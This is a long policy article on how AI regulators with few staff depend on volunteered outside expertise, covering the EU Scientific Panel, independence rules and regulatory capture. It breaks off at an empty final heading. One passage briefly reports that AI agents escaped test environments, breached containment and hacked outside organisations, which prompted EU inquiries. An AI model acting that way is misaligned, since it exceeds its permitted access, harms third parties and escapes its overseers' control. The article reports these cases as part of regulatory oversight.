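# How AI regulators with few technical staff rely on volunteered outside expertise

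## What AI regulators lack and who fills the gap

Public bodies that oversee artificial intelligence employ few people who can test an AI model, so they rely on outside experts. Academics sit on their panels, company engineers join their working groups, and researchers at safety organisations comment on their draft rules. Much of this is volunteered expertise, meaning technical advice or work from people whom the public body does not employ and to whom it pays at most expenses or a small fee. Drug and environmental regulators have worked this way for decades. AI regulators started recently, and they have a particular reason to rely on outsiders, because most of the people who understand the strongest models work for the companies that build them.

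### Judging a safety evaluation

One ordinary task for a regulator is deciding whether a developer did adequate testing before reporting that its new model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The main evidence is often a low score on a set of test questions. That score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out, since performance depends heavily on scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that finding the limit of a model's ability takes experiments with different set-ups. Evaluators then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it got an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

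The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a hiring call for the team that enforces the EU AI Act, in effect lists the skills involved. For the weapons case, the official would want several people, few of whom could do the others' work. One would run model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to expose its failings), another would know how users prompt models to bypass their safeguards, and a third would specialize in biological risk. An auditor would compare the developer's procedure with the legal requirements, and a lawyer would say whether a shortfall counts as an infringement.

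Regulators also need access to the model. The developer's document shows what the developer chose to test. To find what it left out, regulators usually have to run their own tests, preferably before release and on a version without the safety filters, which can hide an ability that a determined user might still reach. Running a model thousands of times on long tasks also takes computing power, but in IFP's budget for a well-equipped US testing centre, computing costs 8% as much as staff and overheads.

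### Powers, staff and money

Only some of the bodies that do this work can compel companies to cooperate, among them the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request access to the models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Its investigators may interview company staff, and Brussels can cut a company off from the EU market, as McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Before August, access depended on the companies' cooperation. The new powers made it mandatory "where necessary", according to a reply from the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, to a member of the European Parliament, covered by Pisonero Hernández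 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Under the Act, national authorities hold the legal powers over most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Spain set up a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the Act had passed; many other countries gave the job to existing regulators. The Act requires every government to give its authority adequate money and staff, and to tell the Commission every two years how much of each the authority has. The heaviest part of the national work has yet to begin because the EU has delayed key rules for high-risk systems (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

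The two best-known testing bodies have no powers of this kind. The US Commerce Department's centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in 2025, and became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in 2026. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed its findings. Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* focuses on this weakness. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

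Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of a government department and also lacks regulatory powers. The institute says it can use leading models before release and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. But where no law compels a company to hand over a model, the institute has access only as long as the company agrees.

The figures below come from different months, and two are from 2025. UK AISI's total headcount dates from August of that year, and the AI Office's budget dates from that autumn, when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared it with the British one.

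| Body | Can it compel companies? | Staff | Money | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Yes | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (2026) | €46.5 million (2025) | Pisonero Hernández; Transformer |
| CAISSI (US) | No | Less than a third of UK AISI's (mid-2026) | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Transformer; IFP |
| UK AISI | No | About 250 (August 2025); now more than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | Transformer; AI Security Institute |

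Some of the published figures seem to conflict. ABC News puts the US budget at about an eighth of the British one, and Transformer puts it at a little over a sixth. Congress appropriated $10 million for the year, and a government technology fund lent another $10 million spread over two years. IFP and Transformer count the loan, while ABC News leaves it out. The European headcounts are harder to reconcile. Stan gives 36 people for the unit with the new powers, and McNeil reported three days later that the office was adding 38. Yet in late September the New York Times, in a piece that Uuk summarises, still counted only about 40 in the safety unit. The reporters probably defined the team differently, but none of them puts the safety unit much above 40.

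The Commission expects to fill about 40 contract posts in the AI Office over 2027, but some will go to lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the whole round depends on budget talks. The office could fine the largest companies billions of euros, yet its safety unit is the size of a small start-up. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people between them. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises a further £120 million to UK AISI, which has the strongest technical staff but no power to order anyone to do anything.

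### What the public bodies pay

The AI Office is recruiting its technology specialists as contract agents in the EU's function group IV. From July 2025, starting pay in that group ranged from €4,449 to €8,250 a month, depending on grade, according to Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), a pay table from another EU body. Experience determines the grade, and most recruits start low on the scale. Under the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), someone with ten years' experience starts at grade 14. If the AI Office follows the same rule, that person would earn about €60,400 a year before allowances, taxed at the low rates that apply to EU staff.

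Government pay for technical staff is higher in Washington than in London. The Institute for Progress (IFP) uses $195,200 as the typical salary for a technical employee, which was the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and thinks senior researchers would need more. In London, the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. The institute adds a "technical allowance" to a civil service base salary, and this makes up nearly half the total at the top of the range.

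These salaries are far below industry pay. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that technical workers at the top AI companies could easily earn seven figures a year, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars, while recent AI Office advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000.

Hiring rules and delays, as well as pay, make it hard for the EU's AI Office to recruit. Candidates for the 2027 posts must hold EU citizenship, know two EU languages and pass a standard computer-based test, all for a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to six years at most. UK AISI, by contrast, says it can take nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Transformer found that some candidates had accepted other jobs while waiting for the AI Office to process their applications, and that at least two AI Office staff had left for UK AISI during 2025. The post of head of AI safety was still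 vacant that autumn, though the Commission has since filled it, as reported in MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Government bodies do attract some good people, such as Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI and is head of AI safety at the US centre. But they attract few, so they have to get the rest of their expertise elsewhere.

### The forms of outside help

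A standing panel is a fixed group of named experts, appointed for a term, who answer a public body's questions on request. The AI Office has the Scientific Panel, 60 outside experts who serve under independence rules, and the United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI that is not attached to a regulator. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, notes that panels are cheap and quick to set up. However, officials can ignore the advice a panel gives.

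Members of a stakeholder forum represent interests such as large companies, start-ups, consumer groups and trade unions. The AI Act also creates a forum of this kind, called the advisory forum. The distinction between a forum and a panel is easily lost in practice. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines in 2019, mixed scholars with company representatives. Von Knebel recounts the complaint that only four of its 52 members were ethicists and that it removed its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

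Consortia do joint technical work. The US centre launched one in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits, which contribute staff time to shared projects such as developing test methods. These outsiders produce part of what the government later uses. Von Knebel worries that a regulator may come to depend on its partners' infrastructure or money.

Secondments and fellowships place a person inside a public body for months or years, often with the home employer or a foundation paying some or all of the salary. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state governments and certain non-profits, but not companies, lend staff to federal agencies in this way. IFP considers such loans a stopgap, too piecemeal to sustain even a minimal US centre. Evidence is mixed on how movement between industry and government affects officials. Von Knebel cites studies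 in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tough, and others in which commissioners who later joined industry became friendlier to it in their last year in office.

In drafting groups, outsiders write the text as well as giving advice. The European Commission put independent experts in charge of four working groups for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, and the process had nearly a thousand participants. The code came out in July 2025, and 27 companies had signed it by mid-September.

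Written comment is the most open form of outside input and perhaps the most lopsided. Anyone may answer a consultation, but a useful answer takes knowledge and staff time, which companies have and most citizens do not. A few regulators try to correct for this. Canada's energy regulator funds individuals and non-profits outside the industry to prepare evidence, and two Peruvian regulators publish a table explaining why they accepted or dismissed each comment.

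Companies provide money and model credits as well as people. OpenAI put £5.6 million into UK AISI's fund for alignment research (work on making AI systems act as intended), and Microsoft also pledged support, according to the UK government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory, a research body separate from UK AISI, will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

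### Three meanings of "unpaid"

People call advisers "unpaid" in at least three situations. Sometimes nobody pays them, as when a doctoral student reads a draft code over a weekend and sends in corrections. Far more often, an employer or funder pays. An engineer who spends a week in a working group costs the regulator nothing but still draws a salary from a company that the regulator supervises. A researcher at a safety organisation may live on a grant from a foundation with its own views on AI policy, and a professor on a university salary may run a laboratory partly on company money. In other cases, the public body pays a token fee, typically travel costs and a daily allowance well below a consultant's rate.

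Calling an adviser a volunteer means that the regulator doesn't pay them, so readers can infer very little from the word about the adviser's independence. To learn whose money might influence the advice, one has to ask who pays for the adviser's time. Relying on advisers whom nobody pays is also a problem, because only some people can afford to work for nothing.

### Conflicts of interest and capture

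A conflict of interest is a tie, usually financial, that could sway an adviser's judgement on the matter at hand. Suppose a public body asks a panel member about an AI developer's safety evaluation, and she owns shares in that developer. She has a conflict even if she would have given the same answer without the shares. She should already have listed them on a declaration of interests, a form that covers ties which could affect, or seem to affect, her independence. The public body can then require recusal, which means she steps aside from this decision but stays on the panel, or grant a waiver, which lets her take part despite the known conflict, usually because nobody else knows the subject as well.

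Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry or another special interest. It can happen even when no adviser has a conflict of interest. Officials may come to see company staff as colleagues and defer to them, which von Knebel calls cultural capture. Officials may also be overwhelmed by the volume and complexity of the information they receive, giving those who supply it control over regulatory decisions. The American law professor Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". Having few staff makes this easier, and so does epistemic dependence, which means having to take an expert's word for something because one cannot check the reasons for it.

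### The American rules for advisory committees

The United States has the most developed law on outside advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It applies when a federal agency, seeking collective advice, sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, and the agency must guard against undue influence from any special interest or from the agency itself. The committee announces its meetings in advance and holds them in public, and the public can inspect its minutes, working papers and reports.

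The Act allows an agency to close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified material, and a serious discussion of an unreleased model would probably involve one or the other. The Act also covers only groups. It does not apply to a single consultant, an academic on loan to the agency's staff, or a gathering where people give individual opinions without seeking a common view.

Separate ethics laws govern the members, and the rules that apply depend largely on how the agency classifies them. A special government employee is a temporary adviser, paid or unpaid, whom the government expects to serve no more than 130 days in a year. These advisers serve as individual experts and file financial disclosures, which are usually confidential. A criminal statute bars them from working on matters that affect their own financial interests or those of their outside employers. The agency can waive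 the bar for a committee member if it certifies that the need for that person's services outweighs the potential conflict.

A representative member speaks for an interest group, such as chip makers or a trade union, and so does not count as a government employee. The conflict-of-interest statute does not apply, because everyone on the committee is presumed to know whose interests the member represents. This works well enough when the member really is an advocate, but badly when an agency appoints a company engineer as a representative even though it wants her technical judgement. The committee then receives seemingly neutral expertise from someone who has disclosed nothing about her shares.

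The European Commission's rules for expert groups similarly distinguish individuals who serve in a personal capacity, and must declare their interests, from those who represent an interest that stakeholders share. Britain has no equivalent statute and relies on codes of practice.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are three main positions on volunteered expertise. The first is that it is a sound way to inform a regulator if independence rules govern who gives it and how. The second is that it gives influence to the regulated companies, because they employ or fund so many of the people who are able to help. The third is that governments should hire experts instead of relying on volunteers. IFP estimates that a fully equipped US centre would cost about as much as one fighter jet a year.

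People who hold these views disagree on five questions, most of which have been debated for longer in other fields than in AI. Can officials judge advice that they cannot check? Do financial ties change what advisers recommend? When a public body excludes people with ties, how much bias does it remove, and how much knowledge does it lose? Does disclosure protect the regulator? Who pays the advisers when the government does not?

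## The case for outside advisers under independence rules

Regulators would have reason to use volunteered expertise even if governments paid as well as AI companies do, because knowledge of the strongest models goes out of date quickly. A specialist who joins a ministry often gives up the research that made her useful to it. On this view, she may do better to keep her research job and advise the regulator part-time, as long as nobody with a stake in the outcome is paying her.

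*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) applies this reasoning to the EU. Kai Zenner heads the office of Axel Voss, the MEP who wanted a larger AI Office, but wrote the article in a personal capacity. He thinks earlier European expert groups had too many generalists, who followed the policy debate closely but knew little about the latest technical work. He asked for members in their twenties and thirties who were working on frontier AI, not "a panel of retirees". He cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the example to follow, and credits much of its adoption to the outside vice-chairs, who had hands-on experience and worked very long hours.

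Knowledge of what AI systems can do goes out of date quickly. For example, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, has a passage on its website about what AI systems will probably be able to do at some point. METR removed a mention of finding new cybersecurity exploits from that passage because AI systems can now do this.

Regulators also have reason to look outside because their work covers so many subjects. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists eight fields of expertise, including measuring the computing power used to train a model, protecting a model from theft, and judging whether it could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. An office with such a small safety unit could hardly keep a leading specialist in each field busy all year. The national authorities of 27 countries are even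 less likely to manage this, and the panel's rules allow them to ask to borrow its members.

Outsiders can also say things that officials cannot. An AI Office employee speaks for the Commission, which may have reasons to keep quiet about a model, for instance during trade talks with the country where its developer is based. *Article 68* of the AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) bars panel members from taking instructions from anyone in their work for the panel. They can also start work on a warning about a model without a request from the AI Office.

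Relying on outside advisers works only if they are independent of the companies, partly for legal reasons. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warned that AI companies would be able to overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. It cited a pharmaceutical case from March 2024 in which such a challenge had succeeded. A regulator that relies on an adviser with a conflict of interest therefore risks having its decision overturned as well as getting bad advice.

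### How the Commission chose the panel

The Scientific Panel is the fullest attempt so far to put this position into practice in AI. The European Commission adopted the panel's detailed rules on 7 March 2025 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*. The regulation caps the panel at 60 members and requires a public call for applicants. Members serve as individuals and cannot send a deputy. Their terms last two years, and the Commission can renew them.

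Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of research on AI or its effects. The call was open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, and Zenner reports that hundreds of people applied. The panel was slow to set up, despite the reputation panels have for being quick. The Commission announced its choices on 1 June 2026, almost fifteen months after adopting the regulation and only two months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

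The Commission also had to appoint one to three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as qualified people had applied and the panel still covered the necessary fields. Nationals of these countries had to hold at least four-fifths of the seats. Zenner says that the member states pressed for the quotas, and he doubts that every small country has an expert ready for the job. He wanted the Commission to make full use of the exception to the quotas.

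The European Commission's list of members includes at least one person from every EU country. Of the 60 members, 49 come from countries that count towards the four-fifths quota, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep learning pioneer, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work on policy at OpenAI. The list doesn't name unsuccessful applicants, so readers can't tell from it whether the quotas kept out better candidates.

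Most members work in universities. Others come from independent research groups, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

### What the panel can do

Most of the panel's work is ordinary advice. Members help the AI Office develop tests, decide which models fall under the stricter rules and support national authorities. For each task, after consulting the chair, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. When choosing them, it has to consider their expertise, availability and any conflicts of interest. The Commission pays only these members, and only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

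The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, test the model or place further duties on the developer.

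A simple majority of members must support an alert, or 31 people on a panel of 60. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on it or close it. The office can ask for more information before the two weeks begin. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses a panel's request for company information, but not when it closes an alert.

The panel cannot directly demand that information from a company. A rapporteur must make the request with the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 people. She must show that she needs the information to finish her task and is asking for no more than that. The AI Office weighs her need against the company's trade secrets and may refuse. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company, and only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the reply, for a limited time. Even then,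 the AI Office can withhold the material if it foresees a security risk.

These limits protect companies' secrets, and companies probably wouldn't answer candidly without that protection. The limits also mean that if the panel voted on an alert based on confidential documents, three members would have read them and the other 57 would have to rely on those members' account.

### The first six months

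On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, and it was unclear whether the AI Act covered models that escape from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The meeting also covered whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

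On the same day, Virkkunen said publicly that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported. The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, lists no opinions on any subject, so it doesn't show whether the panel agreed. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, with exceptions for trade secrets, confidential business information and the EU's strategic interests.

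Panel members contributed to the investigation by supplying questions for the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission describes these as the AI Office's own requests, so the panel seems to have helped informally, without the vote by a third of its members.

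On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. AI Office staff described their first enforcement actions and invited members to propose topics. The members then worked on the scope of their first projects, which cover evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

This modestly supports the case for outside advisers. The AI Office could call on specialists in loss of control within months of appointing them, and it used their input. But the public cannot tell which questions came from the panel or whether they were better than the ones officials would have written anyway. There is also no published case yet of the panel giving the Commission unwelcome advice, which would be the best evidence that outsiders speak more freely.

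### A separate place for interested parties

Supporters of independence rules can keep companies off the panel and still include them in the discussion, because companies can sit on the Advisory Forum, the Act's stakeholder body. The forum has 174 members, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). Universities and civil society groups are also members, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, its fundamental rights agency and the bodies that write technical standards have permanent seats.

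The Forum divides its leadership between commercial and non-commercial interests. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members elected a co-chair for each side, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The commercial co-chair is an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, and the non-commercial co-chair is deputy director of the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Members also adopted rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents.

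The European Commission has slightly blurred the distinction between the panel and the Forum. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), its press release announcing both bodies, it promised "independent" expertise from the Forum too, even though some of the Forum's members work for companies that the Act regulates. ICCL's letter suggested that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts, those with conflicts should join the Forum rather than the panel.

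### What the independence rule covers

The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the regulation, members may not be employed by a provider during their term or have a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

The Commission left that last phrase out of its call for applicants, which bans any employment or contract with a provider from the day a person applies. This would be hard to apply literally, because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. The Act also defines "provider" very broadly, to include any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. Most of the panel works in universities, and a university that built a chatbot for its students could qualify as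 a provider.

In practice, the Commission has to judge which ties matter. The regulation sets binding rules on what members may do during their term, but it also lets the Commission set selection criteria in the call for applications. A contract might therefore be enough to reject an applicant but not to dismiss a member.

Members must also declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. These cover much more than the ban does, including interests from the past five years and those of close family.

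| A member's tie | Does the ban cover it? | Must the member declare it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at an AI provider | Yes | Yes |
| Personal contract with a provider, such as paid red-teaming | Yes, if it could affect independence | Yes |
| Job at a provider that ended before the member applied | No | Yes, if it was within the past five years |
| Shares in a provider | The ban does not mention shares | Yes, above €10,000 or from 5% of the votes |
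| Provider's grant to the member's laboratory | Probably not, if the contract is with the university | Yes, if it was within the past five years |
| Employer's agreement to test a provider's models | Not as written | Probably, if the provider gives money, credits or other support |

If an applicant answers "yes" on the form, officials decide whether the declared interest is a conflict. If it is, they can reject her, or appoint her but keep her out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

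The Commission may dismiss a member who no longer meets the independence or confidentiality rules and replace them with someone from a reserve list of qualified applicants. Under the call, it may also dismiss members who can no longer contribute effectively, which is a vaguer ground. Neither the rules nor the call allows dismissal for unwelcome advice. Still, the Commission chooses the members, appoints the rapporteurs, controls access to company documents and decides whose term to renew. The rules therefore protect the panel's independence from companies better than its independence from the Commission.

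### Members from evaluation organisations

The rule is hardest to apply to people from organisations that test models under agreements with the developers. Zenner thought an effective panel had to include independent evaluators, because they have experience assessing what models can do but don't work for the developers. The Commission appointed people with this background. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Hjalmar Wijk was the lead author of a 2024 METR study that compared AI agents with human researchers. Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit (CAIS, 2026).

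METR is a useful test case because it has publicly described its dealings with companies. It is funded by donations and states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Previously, its founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, though not from senior decision-makers. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

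METR does receive access and computing credits. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It also uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from companies for evaluations, research and engineering. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four of these developers let its staff use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In October, a METR team began getting access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

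Suppose a METR employee sits on the panel. Her contract is with METR, which has its own agreement with Anthropic. The regulation's ban covers contracts between "the expert" and a provider, so as written it lets her serve. That could change if she signed a confidentiality agreement with Anthropic in her own name. The Commission would then have to decide whether this contract with a provider could affect her independence. Under the literal wording of the call, having such an agreement would have barred her from applying.

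She would probably have to declare the free credits, because the form covers non-monetary support for a member's research organisation. The Commission could then require her to recuse herself from matters involving the companies that provide the credits. But METR has worked with five of the largest developers. If she stepped aside whenever one of them came up, she would miss most discussions of frontier models, including the one about the October incidents, and the panel would lose much of the knowledge the Commission appointed her for.

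Confidentiality also limits her usefulness. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". If she has learned something about Anthropic in confidence, she cannot simply pass it on to the AI Office. Panel members also may not disclose what they learn from their work there. Her experience might still help the AI Office work out what to ask for, but the office would need to use its own powers to get the documents.

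Anthropic's dealings with the British Parliament show that this is a real constraint. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted parts of the published report. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the company would not supply the full text. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

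METR also has a tie to the regulator. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control, one of the panel's first subjects. A panel member from METR might therefore have to judge methods her employer helped design. The ban does not address this because it covers only ties to AI providers.

None of this is evidence that any panel member has given biased advice. The disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Zenner says the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work. He would accept such ties if enough other members had none and the panel as a whole was impartial. ICCL quotes the former US workplace safety chief David Michaels, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

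Zenner's standard is looser than the law, since Article 68 requires every member to be independent. A balanced panel also offers limited protection when a rapporteur and two contributors do most of the work on a task. If all three have ties to the company in question, the independence of the other 57 members helps only if they can check what the three have written. ICCL's standard is clearer, but ICCL was confident that Europe had plenty of excellent academics without conflicts and did not discuss in its letter how many of them had tested an unreleased model. The Commission's approach is closer to Zenner's, and how well it works will depend on whom the Commission assigns to each task.

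### The AI Office's criteria for evaluators

The AI Office is working on a more demanding test of independence for the external evaluators that developers of the most powerful models are supposed to involve. It wants to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and on 15 July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. In October it published a report on the discussion, summarised in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

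Under these criteria, an evaluator should be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". This is broader than the rule for panel members because it applies to the organisation and goes beyond employment and contracts. Anthropic has published similar requirements for its own evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no company money, so operational influence would be the harder question. It needs access to unreleased models for much of its work, and a company can withdraw that access unless the law requires the company to provide it.

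The AI Office will probably end up using the criteria to score some of the people who helped with them, because it selected the workshop's participants largely for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models. The participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, among other things. The office says the report gives only its current views, which may change as the field develops.

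Once the scoring system is in use, the AI Office will have its own assessment of the independence of organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. It could consult that assessment when the Commission chooses a rapporteur from one of them, though the panel's rules do not require it to.

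## The case that outside advice lets industry steer regulation

Independence rules like the EU's cover jobs, contracts and shareholdings that connect an adviser to a company. People who worry about regulatory capture think such rules miss most of the problem. Companies can influence which questions officials ask, what information they have, whose opinions they respect and what academics choose to study. An adviser with no such ties can then give honest advice that suits the companies, because they influenced most of what she relied on. A regulator with few technical staff is especially exposed because it can check little of the advice.

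Wei, Ezell and colleagues set out this case in detail in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They define capture as a policy outcome that both results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. They also accept that some industry participation is unavoidable and useful, since officials learn from it.

Critics disagree about whether capture makes rules too strict or too weak. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors. The law professor Gregory Dickinson applies this argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on general law, such as contract and liability for harm, than on new rules for each technology. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed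 feared the opposite, that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

### Setting the agenda

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials consider and how they define them. It is hard to notice because nobody has to give a false answer. For example, a company might host a workshop for policymakers on the main risks of AI and choose which ones to cover. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the attention to text and image generators had left policing, military and surveillance uses neglected. Others worried that companies' voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, would become the starting point for regulation.

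Choosing a measure can have the same effect. If a company persuades officials to judge fairness by the demographic variety of the people in generated images, the company can score well while officials ignore its effect on jobs. Advisers who design a regulator's tests have much of this power. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel had some of it in November, when AI Office staff invited them to propose topics.

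A former congressional staffer thought companies preferred to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using its own statistics. The company knows more of the numbers and can always produce new ones. Groups that care about the issue but employ no engineers drop out of the discussion. This complicates the case for giving regulators more technical advice, although Wei and colleagues agree that governments need technical expertise to make good policy.

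### Information capture

US agencies generally must invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. Wendy Wagner argued in a 2010 *Duke Law Journal* article that this process favors participants with the resources to submit a lot of technical material, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Suppose an agency with two engineers receives 40 reports of 200 pages each from companies. The engineers cannot read 8,000 pages closely in the time they have, so they rely on the companies' own summaries. Consumer groups cannot read it all either, so they have trouble contesting the reports. Even if everything in the reports is true, the companies gain influence because nobody else can work out which parts matter.

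Companies can also do the reverse and withhold information. Wei and colleagues call this information management and count it as another form of information capture, so they use the term more broadly than Wagner does. Their interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that developers say little about their training data. Companies may also publicise selected examples of responsible use to suggest that regulation is unnecessary. For a regulator without the power to demand documents, withholding is probably the bigger problem, since officials can at least ask for help reading a long report.

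### Shared status and outlook

In a 2013 study of financial regulation, the legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, know or look up to. This can happen without anyone paying the officials or offering them a job.

None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak says financial regulators identified with finance. The experts were more concerned about the influence of status. One said that company executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date, and claim that people who really build AI understand it too well to be afraid of it. Another thought politicians adopted executives' views partly because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

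Kai Zenner has a good technical reason for wanting young, practising researchers on the EU's panel instead of "retirees". But his view is uncomfortably close to what these executives say about their critics. A regulator that defines expertise as recent work on the strongest models will mostly find it among people who have worked for or with the developers.

Declarations of interests don't help much here, because they don't cover whom an adviser admires or who her friends are. Many of the interviewees thought targeted measures could do little about cultural capture. Wei and colleagues suggest recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds and making them aware of the problem.

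### Industry money in universities

The academics whom regulators often consult as a neutral alternative to company staff can also depend on industry. Companies fund university laboratories and sponsor conferences, and academics who study large models often need a company's computing power. This can push research towards questions that are useful to the company providing it.

A company doesn't need to change anyone's mind to benefit. As one of the experts pointed out to Wei and colleagues, it can support people who already agree with it. It might endow a professorship for one of them, pay for time off teaching or offer a seat on an advisory board. Each of these academics remains sincere and writes what she would have written anyway, but the ones whose views suit the company have more time, more students and a higher profile. When a regulator looks for leading experts, it finds more of them.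 (Philanthropic foundations that pay for advisers and fellows can have a similar effect.)

Industry ties are common even among the industry's critics. The AI ethics researcher described asking a group of people at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

### What 17 policy experts thought

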